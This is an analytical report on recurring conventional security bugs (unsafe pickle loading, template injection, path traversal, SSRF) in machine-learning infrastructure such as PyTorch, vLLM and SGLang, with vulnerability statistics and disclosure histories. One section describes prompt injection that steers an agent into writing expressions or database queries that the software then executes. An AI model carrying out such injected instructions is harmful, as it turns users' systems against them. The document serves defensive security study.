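# Recurring Classic Security Bugs in Machine Learning Infrastructure and What They Imply for Lab Security

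## The bug classes and the machinery they appear in

Machine learning infrastructure is the software that gathers an AI model's training data, runs the training, stores the resulting model, uses it to answer users' requests, and tests it. Nearly all of this software is conventional code that opens files, unpacks archives, fetches web addresses and passes messages between machines, so it has the same kinds of bugs as a payroll system or an online shop. Security researchers sort bugs into classes, each a kind of programming mistake that recurs in many unrelated programs and has a known general remedy.

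Four classes of bug recur in machine learning tools. Unsafe deserialization lets stored or transmitted bytes run code when a program rebuilds objects from them. In template injection, a program treats an outsider's text as a template and executes the instructions in it. Path traversal lets a supplied file name make a program read or write outside its intended folder. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) lets an outsider make a server send network requests of the outsider's choosing. At worst, these bugs allow remote code execution, which means an outsider can run programs on someone else's machine.

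None of the four bug classes is specific to AI. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the main public catalogue of bug classes, lists all four under *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, a category it added in April 2026. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses common in most kinds of software. It lists weaknesses that only AI systems have in a separate category, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*.

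### One model's route

A language model goes through several stages between raw data and its first users. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, keep their pipelines private, but open-source tools do the same jobs, and their documentation shows where outside data comes in. This section looks for the trust boundary at each stage, the line where software must treat incoming data as possibly hostile.

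To build a training dataset, collection software downloads web pages, archives, and files that strangers have uploaded to a model hub (a site for sharing models and datasets, such as Hugging Face). Programmers expect bad content in these files but are more likely to forget about the file names. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the catalogue entry for path traversal, includes a case in which a product for managing training datasets saved downloads under names supplied by the remote server, so a hostile server could overwrite other files on the machine. The trust boundary is at the download, before the software unpacks or names anything.

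The training run then spreads over many machines, which constantly exchange numbers and instructions. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training models, handles this communication. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, its distributed features include no authorization, for performance reasons. They send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and execute whatever work they receive. Anybody with access to the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the user who started the training. The security boundary is the outer edge of the cluster's network, and PyTorch adds no other inside it.

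A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. PyTorch saves and loads models with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, as The Hacker News' *PyTorch* notes. Loading a pickle file is closer to running it than to reading it, so a team that builds on somebody else's checkpoint crosses a trust boundary when it loads the file.

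Finished checkpoints go to a registry, a store from which other machines fetch a particular version. The registry receives archives from uploaders and may unpack them, so uploads cross a trust boundary. Downloads cross another, because the machine that fetches a model also receives labels and checksums that somebody else wrote. MITRE lists a tool for managing language models that did not check the format of a checksum from an untrusted registry, which made path traversal possible on the fetching machine.

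A serving framework, such as the open-source vLLM, loads a model's weights into memory and runs users' requests through them. vLLM takes in weights, settings, and a chat template from the model's publisher. Users send it text and sometimes web addresses of images or audio for the server to fetch. Large models also need several machines for serving, and vLLM's *Security* warns that all traffic between those machines is insecure by default. An operator has to guard the boundary differently for the publisher's files, users' requests, and traffic between machines.

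The last component is the evaluation harness, which gives a model test tasks, runs its output and scores the result. On a programming test, the outside data is code that the model wrote and no person has read. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, is supposed to form the boundary, but how well it works depends on its settings. vLLM's optional demonstration tool for running model-written Python faces the same problem. It runs the code in a container, but the vLLM project warns that by default the container has no network isolation and may reach internal services.

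### How data turns into instructions

All four bug classes come from the same mistake. A program receives input that its author thought of as data, and treats part of it as an instruction to carry out or an address to follow.

Deserialization is the clearest case. A pickle file is like the sheet of instructions a removal firm packs with the furniture for setting a room up again. The crew at the other end follow every line, so if somebody on the way has added one about leaving the front door open, they do that too. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that the format stores functions and classes by name, without their code, and that Python looks the names up again on loading. *PEP 307* (van Rossum and Peters, 2003), a design document by Python's creator and a colleague, states that the loader then calls the named function with the arguments in the file and fills in the object's contents,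 which means that whoever wrote the file chooses what runs.

That document also records that, in January 2003, Van Rossum and Peters removed checks that had stopped Python from calling functions nobody had marked as safe for loading. They said the checks gave "a false sense of security" because nobody had audited the code and known bugs made the checks easy to get around. They preferred users to know that the format was insecure, so they replaced the checks with a warning: "Do not unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source." In August 2019, lordmauve (2019) asked on Python's bug tracker for a plainer warning with pointers to safer tools, and the current text has both. So the people who adopted pickle for model files had a warning available from the start.

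The standard remedy is a data-only format, which cannot express instructions. JSON, a common text format, is the usual example, and PyTorch recommends safetensors for model weights. Data-only formats are less flexible than pickle; JSON, for instance, handles only a few basic types by default. Where a team cannot give up pickle, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) advises restricting what the loader may call and signing data that crosses a trust boundary. A signature shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but it does not help if the file was already unsafe when the signer received it.

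Restricted loading has repeatedly had security flaws. A policy shipped with PyTorch 2.6 described the library's restricted mode as secure "to our knowledge". *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), from OSV's open database of flaws in open-source packages, reports that a model file could run commands despite this mode in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed this, but OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) later reported a different flaw in the same mode. MITRE's *CWE-502*, the entry for this bug class, describes a list of permitted types as useful but insufficient alone, because researchers keep finding new ways to misuse permitted types.

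Template injection requires a template engine, a program that fills the gaps in a prepared text. Most engines also accept small expressions, so that a template can repeat a line or do arithmetic. Teaching slides from the University of Cagliari use the example of a page that greets its visitor. When John types his name, the page prints "Welcome, John!" Another visitor types a calculation that comes to 49, written in the engine's notation. A safe page prints the calculation as typed, but a vulnerable page inserts it into the template before the engine runs, so the visitor sees "Welcome, 49!" This calculation is harmless, but some engines allow expressions that do much more.

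According to PortSwigger's *Server-side template injection*, the security company's own 2015 research paper was the first to document the technique. The Cagliari slides note that the flaw may have existed before anyone described it. MITRE added *CWE-1336* to its catalogue in 2021, and the entry recommends choosing a template engine with a sandbox or restricted mode and enabling that mode.

*Server-Side Template Injection* (Kettle, 2015) traces the bug to two origins, a developer's mistake and the deliberate exposure of templates to outsiders as a feature. Language models introduced the second kind of exposure through chat templates. A chat template ships with a model and arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, marking which words came from the user and which from the model. Different models expect different arrangements, so it makes sense for the publisher to supply the template.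 But this means the serving software runs, by design, a template written by an outsider. Keeping outsiders' text out of the template is then no defence, which leaves the sandbox as the main one. MITRE lists a language-model library that parsed prompt templates without a sandbox and so allowed code execution.

Path traversal occurs when a program that should only open files in one folder accepts a file name that points outside it. The name can include steps up and out of the folder, or give a complete address elsewhere on the disk. The catalogue entry dates from 2006, and MITRE cites a chapter on the subject in Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code*, a 2002 Microsoft Press textbook.

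The remedy is for the program to first work out the full location the name leads to, and only then check that it is inside the permitted folder. MITRE advises against relying on a filter that deletes suspicious characters from the name. Its examples include a text-generation tool whose list of forbidden characters omitted the backslash, which Windows uses to separate folders. When the files are few and known, a better remedy is for the program to accept only a number and look up the matching file.

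Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is possible when a server fetches addresses that users supply. The server is inside the firewall, where other machines answer its requests, so unless it blocks those machines' addresses, an outsider can use it to retrieve data they could not reach directly. MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry dating from 2013, cites a 2008 paper on web portals by Deral Heiland and several talks and articles from 2012. One machine learning example is a language-model toolkit that fetched images from any address, a flaw attackers used in April 2026.

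The standard fix is a list of allowed destinations. vLLM has such a setting for media URLs, and the project recommends that operators also consider refusing redirects, since an allowed site could otherwise redirect the server to a forbidden one. For products that must fetch from any site, MITRE suggests blocking internal addresses. It rates that measure as only moderately effective, though it may be the strongest one available.

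The word "classic" fits path traversal and unsafe deserialization, which have been documented for more than twenty years. It fits the other two slightly less well, because SSRF is younger and template injection got its name only eleven years ago. Still, all four were in the literature before PyTorch first appeared in 2016.

### Reading a vulnerability record

Most of the public evidence about these bugs comes in a few standard forms. A CVE is the public identifier of one specific vulnerability in one product. A CWE is a bug class in MITRE's catalogue, and thousands of CVEs can share one CWE. GCVE, a European vulnerability database, links 5,884 records to unsafe deserialization in software of all kinds on its page *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*. It has 15,997 records for path traversal and, on its page *Common Weakness Enumeration*, only 477 for template injection. The database includes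 both CVE records and GitHub's advisories, so the same flaw can be counted twice. MITRE also labels AI products as a setting in which unsafe deserialization, path traversal and SSRF are "often prevalent", but gives no figures.

JFrog's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), for example, describes CVE-2026-65921, a flaw in Artifactory, the JFrog product that companies use to store software packages and other files. JFrog issued the record itself. This is normal, because the CVE programme authorizes many vendors to number flaws in their own products, but it means that the description and severity score come from the vendor. According to the one-sentence description, a weak path check let entries land outside the intended location when Artifactory unpacked an archive, so the flaw is classed as CWE-22 (path traversal). Administrators most need the list of six affected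 version ranges that follows. Each range ends just before a corrected release, and any version outside them counts as unaffected.

Then comes the severity score, CVSS, on a scale from 0 to 10. JFrog gave 8.8, and a string of letters beside the number shows how it got there. An attacker could work over the network, without special conditions and without help from another user, but needed an ordinary account; success would do high damage to secrecy, integrity and availability. Version 3.1 of CVSS turns each answer into a number and adds two parts:

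Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the sum of 8.71 becomes a score of 8.8. The factor 0.62 reflects the attacker's need for an ordinary account. If the attacker needs no account, the factor becomes 0.85 and the score rises to 9.8.

A flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a score of 9.8, and its record also appears on the GCVE page. A malicious model file could run code despite the library's "safe mode". HiddenLayer, the security firm that issued the record, marked the flaw as needing no user action, although somebody has to load the file. The January 2026 advisory for PyTorch also concerns a malicious file, but it marks user action as required and gives a score of 8.8. The one-point difference thus comes from whether opening a file counts as user action. CVSS also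 doesn't account for what the machine holds. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives an SSRF flaw in the same Artifactory a medium score of 6.5. Whether medium is right for a given company depends on which internal services its server can reach.

Within an hour of publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added an assessment to the JFrog record. CISA listed no known exploitation and rated the bug as not easy to automate, with total technical impact if an attack works. The exploitation entry reflects only the public evidence on the evening of 27 July 2026, so there may have been unreported attacks. The record credits Matthew Bryant of OpenAI with finding the bug. It does not include the number of exposed installations or what they stored.

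CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list of flaws that it knows attackers have used. CyStack's *CWE-502*, a page of a security vendor's database, counts 9 KEV entries among 1,022 deserialization flaws from the past year, under one per cent. Although a KEV entry is strong evidence of real attacks, a flaw's absence from the list is weak evidence of safety, particularly for software that runs inside private clusters, where victims may not notice an attack or may not disclose it.

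### Habits that invite these bugs

These bugs keep coming back, even though the remedies are old, partly because research code goes into production. Pickle can save a very large range of Python objects with little effort, which suits a researcher in the middle of an experiment, and an engineer then inherits the files. Demonstration code also ends up in production. vLLM's tool for running model-written code is a reference implementation, and the project suggests that production users consider building a stricter sandbox of their own. That is sound advice, but it leaves the work to the operator at a point when the demonstration already seems to work.

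Models also ship with code. PyTorch warns that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends distributing weights separately from the Python code that uses them. The Keras flaw and the chat template show how hard this separation is to maintain. Publishers have good reasons to include custom parts in a model, and a file that can carry custom parts may also be able to carry hostile ones.

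Machine learning programs often pass Python objects between machines over a network, assuming that every machine on it can be trusted. Maintainers can keep that assumption knowingly. OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) describes a flaw in an older vLLM engine that affects setups splitting a model across several hosts. The maintainers decided not to fix it because the engine was already off by default, they expected few people to use it that way, and the fix was "fairly invasive". They told users to make sure their network was secure instead. Those reasons are reasonable, but they leave network security as the only protection, and a single intruder or badly configured firewall can defeat it.

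PyTorch's policy goes further and does not count any of the risks under its heading on secure use, which include untrusted models and the open distributed features, as vulnerabilities of PyTorch. This is a fair description of what the library promises. But it means that if a company leaves a training cluster open to its whole office network, which PyTorch warns against, no CVE will record the exposure.

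## What counts of reported vulnerabilities show

Several research teams have collected hundreds of vulnerability records for machine learning software and sorted them by bug class. The teams chose their samples in very different ways, but they mostly found familiar mistakes. Such records are much less useful for judging how common these mistakes are, or whether machine learning software is more prone to them than other software.

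### The mathematical libraries

The older studies cover the libraries that do the arithmetic. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined seven of them as they stood in September 2021, including PyTorch, NumPy and Google's TensorFlow. The researchers searched the libraries' change histories by keyword, read the 5,609 candidate changes by hand, and kept 683 that fixed a security flaw.

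Memory errors, such as failing to release memory after use, made up 33% of the 683 flaws. Numeric errors made up 28.9%; a typical one is a multiplication whose result is too big for its variable. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, made up 14%. The remaining 62 flaws (9%) fell outside the researchers' five groups. None of those groups covers path traversal, unsafe deserialization, SSRF or template injection, so these four classes together account for at most 62 flaws.

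Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, found a similar pattern in 3,049 flaws in five frameworks up to January 2023. Two of the researchers labelled the flaws independently and agreed almost completely. They traced 950 flaws to poor control of memory and other resources, and 418 to faulty calculation. The 950 include some path traversal and code injection, because MITRE puts both in the same broad category in its catalogue. This is roughly the mix to expect from large C++ programs that handle huge arrays, since C++ leaves much of the memory management to the programmer.

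### The software around language models

Newer studies look at the software built around large language models (LLMs). *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) draws on GitHub's public advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. A search for words such as "llm", "openai" and "vllm" returned 295 advisories on 133 packages. Because keywords also catch irrelevant software, the researchers checked what each package does. They judged 84 packages (226 advisories) to be LLM software and 16 (34 advisories) to be tools that LLM systems often use. The other 33 packages had little to do with LLMs, but the paper's counts of bug classes still include their 35 advisories.

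Shifat and colleagues based those counts on the CWE labels already on each advisory. Code injection (CWE-94), in which an outsider's input ends up in code that the program runs, appears 24 times. Command injection (CWE-77), in which the input ends up in a command, and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) each appear 22 times.

These are counts of labels, and one advisory can carry several. The three counts add up to 68, so at most 68 of the 295 advisories (23%) involve any of them. The minimum is 24 (8%), which would require every advisory with CWE-77 or CWE-502 to also have CWE-94. Adding the 19 uses of CWE-78, a closely related label, raises the maximum only to 87 advisories (29%), although Shifat and colleagues write that injection and deserialization "dominate". The remaining labels are spread widely, with 99 different ones in the whole sample.

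GitHub's figures for 2025 allow a comparison with open-source software in general. The label counts below come from GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. The total of 4,101 reviewed advisories comes from a summary of that post on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

| Bug class | Share of the 295 LLM-related advisories | Share of all 4,101 advisories GitHub reviewed in 2025 |
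|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 6.4% | 16.4% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Unlimited resource allocation (CWE-770) | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 3.7% | 3.5% |

Unsafe deserialization is more than twice as common among the LLM-related advisories as elsewhere, and code injection is nearly three times as common. Path traversal is about equally common in both. Cross-site scripting, in which an outsider's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, is much rarer among the LLM-related advisories. It leads MITRE's 2025 ranking for software of all kinds, which draws on 39,080 CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*.

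Programming language probably explains some of the difference. More than half of the LLM-related advisories concern Python packages, compared with about 16% of GitHub's reviewed advisories overall, and pickle is a Python format. Other Python software would be a fairer baseline, but GitHub's table doesn't list it separately.

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drew on more sources. It started with 4,157 records and, after removing duplicates, irrelevant entries and those from before ChatGPT's release, kept 529 CVEs in 77 open-source projects. Two of the researchers labelled each flaw separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.65 in a first trial and rose to 0.91 after a session to clarify the guidelines, so sorting these flaws evidently takes some judgement even for people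 with security experience.

Path traversal is the most common flaw in this sample, with 121 of the 529 CVEs (22.9%). Injection accounts for 91 (17.2%), faulty access control for 76 (14.4%) and SSRF for 23 (4.3%). Path traversal's share is nearly four times its share of the GitHub advisories. The source of the records may explain much of the gap, since 348 of the CVEs came from huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws in AI software.

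Wang and colleagues classify 431 of the flaws (81.5%) as traditional and 98 (18.5%) as specific to LLMs. But 38 of the 98 are old types of bug in new kinds of file: 28 are unsafe deserialization of model files, seven are template injection through prompt templates, and three are path traversal in the handling of model files. Most of the other 60 are also conventional, including 13 access-control failures in tools for managing LLM projects. In the remaining 24 flaws, or 4.5% of the sample, software trusts a model's output.

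In *An Exploratory Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Deployment Projects*, Rahman, Skjellum and Zhang (2025) studied 149 vulnerabilities listed in GitHub's database for 12 open-source tools that put finished models into service. They chose the tools from the top 100 results of a Google search. Of the 149 vulnerabilities, 68 were critical or high in severity. Two of the researchers sorted all 149 by consequence, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.63, and the first author settled disagreements. Unauthorized access accounted for 62.4%, injection of malicious content for 10.7%, and exposure of information for 9.4%.

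These categories are a poor guide to bug class, because path traversal and a missing password check can both end in unauthorized access. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a default setting in Apache Airflow, a tool that runs jobs in sequence, that gave all users more access than they needed. The fix was to deny everyone access by default. The flaw was critical, with a severity score of 9.3, but it doesn't belong to any of the four classes.

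A much smaller sample covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to files, databases and other tools. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) confirmed 24 CVEs up to February 2026. Seven were command injection, five path traversal and four remote code execution, together 16 of the 24 (66.7%). A few more disclosures could change that share substantially, but the same kinds of bug appear again.

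The same mistakes also appear in projects that did not copy each other's code. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 251 vulnerabilities from 18 projects and grouped the 232 with enough public detail by what triggers them. They found 11 SSRF flaws across seven projects and nine cases of unsafe deserialization during model loading across five. They attribute the repetition to many projects writing their own versions of the same functions. For instance, two training tools each let a user choose a file and then loaded it unsafely, although the code between those two steps was quite different.

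Reported vulnerabilities have therefore shifted from memory and arithmetic errors towards injection, path traversal and deserialization. Most of this change seems to come from new software. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the nine training frameworks still have mainly memory corruption and resource management flaws. The newer kinds of flaw are concentrated in other software, especially front ends and applications, which have 210 of the CVEs.

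Differences in sampling also explain part of the change. The older teams read code fixes, most of which never had a CVE, while the newer ones used published reports. The mix differs again in the packages that LLM projects depend on. According to *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), the most common class in those packages is denial of service, in which an attacker overloads or crashes a program. No team has followed one library through both periods with the same method, so nobody knows how much the mix has changed within a single library such as PyTorch.

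### Flaws that run through a model's output

The main exception is software that passes a model's output to an interpreter, a program that executes text as code or as a database query. An outsider can then try to reach the interpreter through prompt injection, which means giving the model text that steers what it writes.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components on huntr's list and found 2,888. Five researchers then assessed whether an attack on each flaw requires a language model to take part. They judged 2,772 to be unrelated to LLMs. Another 75 affected LLM systems but could be exploited without the model taking part. The mix of classes among these 75 looks much like that of conventional software, with path traversal, cross-site scripting,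 SSRF and resource exhaustion prominent.

In the remaining 41 cases, the attack works only through the model, and 65.9% of these cases are injection or code-execution flaws. In 20 of the 41, the software ran code or an expression that the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model chose or filled in an action for a tool to carry out. In a typical flaw, found in Langroid, a library for building AI agents, an attacker could induce the agent to write a hostile expression, which the software then evaluated.

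The sample of 41 is small and not random. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could lie anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The definition also raises the figure, because Ma and colleagues include a flaw in this group only if the model's output or decision leads to the harm, and that usually happens because something runs the output. The 65.9% is therefore more useful as a description of how these attacks work than as a prediction of how often they will occur.

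Of the 41 flaws, 51.2% are critical, a higher share than among the other LLM-related flaws. The paper gives the difference as 15.5 percentage points in the abstract and 28.8 in the body, so it is safer to conclude only that the share is higher.

These flaws take more work to repair than other LLM-related flaws. The median official fix changed 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for the others. In one case, a model's database queries could create files on the server. An AI repair tool rejected queries containing dangerous words, including harmless ones. The developers instead configured the database to block the dangerous operations, however the query was worded. This remedy is as old as the bug class, but someone must first recognize that the model's output is untrusted input.

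Such flaws are still rare in the records. They make up 1.4% of the sample studied by Ma and colleagues, who found only 11 among the 1,229 vulnerabilities in an earlier dataset. But when Shifat and colleagues drew a random 100 of their more relevant advisories, two annotators judged that prompt injection played a part in 18. The share may be rising, since those advisories are more recent on average, but the test was also looser because the annotators did not ask whether the attack would fail without the model.

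### What raises a count

The number of known flaws depends on how many flaws exist and how hard people have looked for them. The five frameworks in Lai and colleagues' study show how much the search effort can matter.

| Framework | Official CVEs | All flaws the researchers found | Lines of code (millions) | Flaws per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 | 2.95 | 730 |
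| OpenCV | 35 | 563 | 1.41 | 400 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 | 1.99 | 109 |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 | 0.07 | 1,050 |
| Keras | 0 | 45 | 0.19 | 232 |

In January 2023 TensorFlow had 407 official CVEs and PyTorch had one, although the two libraries do similar work. These counts probably overstate the difference in safety, because TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories. When the researchers searched the projects' change histories, the ratio fell to about ten to one, or about seven to one per line of code. Caffe ranked fourth by total vulnerabilities but first per line of code.

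Even the last column is a rough guide, because it compares flaws from a project's whole history with its size on one date. The keyword search also picked up changes that mention words like "crash", some of which may not have involved an exploitable flaw.

None of the main studies adjusts its counts for code size, number of users or hours spent looking for vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues come closest, reporting an average of 10 CVEs per project for front ends and applications and 2.3 for serving frameworks. These averages don't account for project size or popularity, so they can't show that serving frameworks are safer.

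Bounties also influence which flaws people look for. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, gathered 6,427 reports from huntr, which used to pay for reports of flaws in open-source software generally. After the security company Protect AI bought it in 2023, huntr shifted its focus to AI and machine learning projects and offered higher bounties. Path traversal is the most common class in its AI reports, at 11.3%. It may really be that common, or bounty hunters may report it often because it is quick to look for and easy to demonstrate.

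JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* argues that machine learning projects have more vulnerabilities than established kinds of software because the field is immature. It cites the 15 critical CVEs that researchers published in two years for MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments and storing models, compared with only two for Jenkins, a long-established tool for building and releasing software. JFrog may be right about immaturity, but the comparison doesn't account for two other explanations. A bounty for AI software raises MLflow's count but not Jenkins's, and researchers had probably found many of Jenkins's worst flaws before those two years began.

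Rising totals are no better as evidence, partly because there is more code to have flaws in. Dong and colleagues counted 124 new AI infrastructure projects in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first quarter of 2026. CVE submissions for software of all kinds also rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to US government figures reported by SecurityWeek. Totals can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. GitHub reviewed fewer advisories in 2025 than in any of the previous three years because it added fewer old flaws to its database, even though newly reported ones grew 19%.

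Inconsistent labels also make the counts less reliable. One template injection flaw in Shifat and colleagues' sample is labeled as code injection, although MITRE has a separate entry for template injection. The study by He and colleagues treats remote code execution as a type of flaw, but it is a result that several types can produce. Wang and colleagues classify unsafe loading of a model file as specific to LLMs, while Ma and colleagues classify it as conventional, so the two studies' headline figures for "conventional" flaws measure different things. The unit of counting is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues found more than 17 variants of the same database injection flaw in one agent library, which could appear in the records as one entry or as many.

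These problems will probably get worse. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add severity scores and other details to CVE records. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would no longer do this promptly for every record. GitHub's reviewers finished reviewing only about 8% of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, according to Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*.

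Severity ratings also depend on the source, which limits their use as a test of whether machine learning software is worse than other software. The share of flaws rated high or critical is 46% in Rahman and colleagues' sample, about 65% in Shifat and colleagues', and 87.5% in the small MCP sample. Ayala and Garcia found 72% among huntr's AI reports, compared with roughly 25% in the national database for 2022. Bounty hunters have good reason to look for severe flaws and to describe what they find as severe.

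Repair rates are the most interesting evidence for "worse", because they depend less on how many people are searching. Ayala and Garcia report that maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws on huntr and 99.7% of the others. But the AI flaws were reported from September 2023 onwards and the others in the two years before that, so maintainers had more time to fix the others. Huntr also changed owners and focus between the two periods. Among the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected, about 80% had a fix. AI projects may be better at repairs than huntr's figures suggest, or maintainers may just tend to publish an advisory once the fix is ready.

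On this evidence, machine learning software has the same kinds of bugs as other software, but a larger share of them involve injection and unsafe deserialization. Nobody has shown that it has more bugs than other software of its size, or than other young software under the same scrutiny.

All of these samples consist almost entirely of open-source software. Rahman and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to proprietary products such as Amazon's SageMaker. The same caution applies to frontier developers' internal tools, whose flaws are rarely recorded publicly. The public records apply directly to a developer's system where it runs PyTorch or vLLM, but the absence of records for the code it has written around them is not evidence that the code is secure or insecure.

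## Flaws repeated across model-serving software

Serving frameworks can help explain how the same mistake ends up in so many projects, which vulnerability counts don't. Their developers work in public, and researchers have traced one flaw, unsafe deserialization of messages between a server's own components, through half a dozen frameworks. Template injection through chat templates has a shorter but similar history.

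### From Llama Stack to ShadowMQ

Several programs, often on several machines, exchange messages to serve a large model. Many frameworks use the messaging library ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately rebuilds the object inside it with pickle, so a developer can move almost any Python object between programs with one line of code. If the developer doesn't check who is sending, anyone who can reach the connection can send a pickle that runs code.

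In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running applications, found this function in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack listened for such messages on the network without authenticating the sender. Meta fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-50050) in October by replacing pickle with JSON. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers of ZeroMQ's Python library also addressed the problem.

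Oligo then searched other serving frameworks and found nearly identical code in five: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft. Oligo published the whole history in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

| Project | Date | State of the repair in November 2025 | Oligo's evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | October 2024 | JSON in place of pickle | None; first case found |
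| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | May 2025 | Old engine not repaired; new default engine unaffected | None, but others copied from it |
| TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | May 2025 | Receiver checks that the sender holds a secret key | Similar code |
| Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | June 2025 | msgpack, a compact data-only format | Logic borrowed from vLLM and SGLang |
| SGLang (no CVE given) | November 2025 | Incomplete | File marked "Adapted from vLLM" |
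| Sarathi-Serve (no CVE given) | November 2025 | None | Similar code |

The evidence of copying is good for two of the six. SGLang's developers wrote in the vulnerable file that they had adapted it from vLLM, and Oligo traced Max Server's logic to both vLLM and SGLang. For TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve, Oligo's report cites only similar code, which is weaker evidence because any two developers who call the convenience function will write almost the same line. Oligo also doesn't show that vLLM took anything from Meta's Llama Stack. The Llama Stack flaw was only the first that researchers found, though The Hacker News calls it the root cause of the others.

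Published accounts disagree about which CVE belongs to vLLM. PointGuard AI's *ShadowMQ* gives CVE-2025-32444, while Oligo and The Hacker News give CVE-2025-30165. The vulnerability databases match Oligo's account. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165*, published in the US national database on 6 May 2025, describes pickled messages sent between machines in a vLLM cluster that runs the older engine. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes a different flaw, in the code that connects vLLM to the Mooncake system. The confusion is understandable, because the Mooncake flaw also combined pickle with ZeroMQ and became public only a week earlier. It could still mislead an operator, because version 0.8.5 fixed the Mooncake flaw but vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix the old engine.

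Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because the new engine is the default, but anyone who kept using the old engine across several machines was still vulnerable. The maintainers' GitHub advisory still contains their decision not to fix the flaw, but its version table now lists 0.10.0 as the patched release, with no explanation of what changed.

The vLLM flaw is also less exposed than the one in Llama Stack. The vulnerable code runs on secondary machines, which connect to a primary machine and load whatever it sends, so an attacker must first control the primary machine or find a way to redirect its traffic. NVD describes the flaw as an "escalation point", a way to get from one compromised machine to all the others. Its severity score is 8.0, compared with 9.8 for the Mooncake flaw, which let connections accept traffic from every network the machine was on.

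### SGLang after the warning

SGLang is the clearest example of what can follow an incomplete repair. Oligo, citing the project's own page, lists xAI, LinkedIn and the largest cloud providers among SGLang's adopters. Orca Security, another security company, counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that loaded pickles. One was in a component for generating images and video that the project added on 5 November 2025, the same month that Oligo published ShadowMQ. The component listened on every network interface and loaded any data it received.

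Igor Stepansky of Orca reported that flaw on 4 February 2026, along with a similar one in a component that a different team maintains. He also reported them to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers prepare a fix before a flaw becomes public. CERT/CC wrote to the maintainers directly on 17 February and got no answer. By 2 March it had drafted its own patch. Orca published its findings on 11 March, still without a reply, and CERT/CC published a note the next day. Both also described a third flaw, which CERT/CC had found in a script for replaying crash reports.

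The public repair began a week later, when a contributor, zwang86 (2026), in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, proposed a restricted version of pickle that would refuse dangerous types, and applied it to all three flaws. One maintainer asked how this would affect performance, and accepted the reported overhead of 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message as negligible. Then another reviewer objected that people could get around restricted loading however carefully the project wrote its lists, and that extending the lists would become "a game of cat and mouse".

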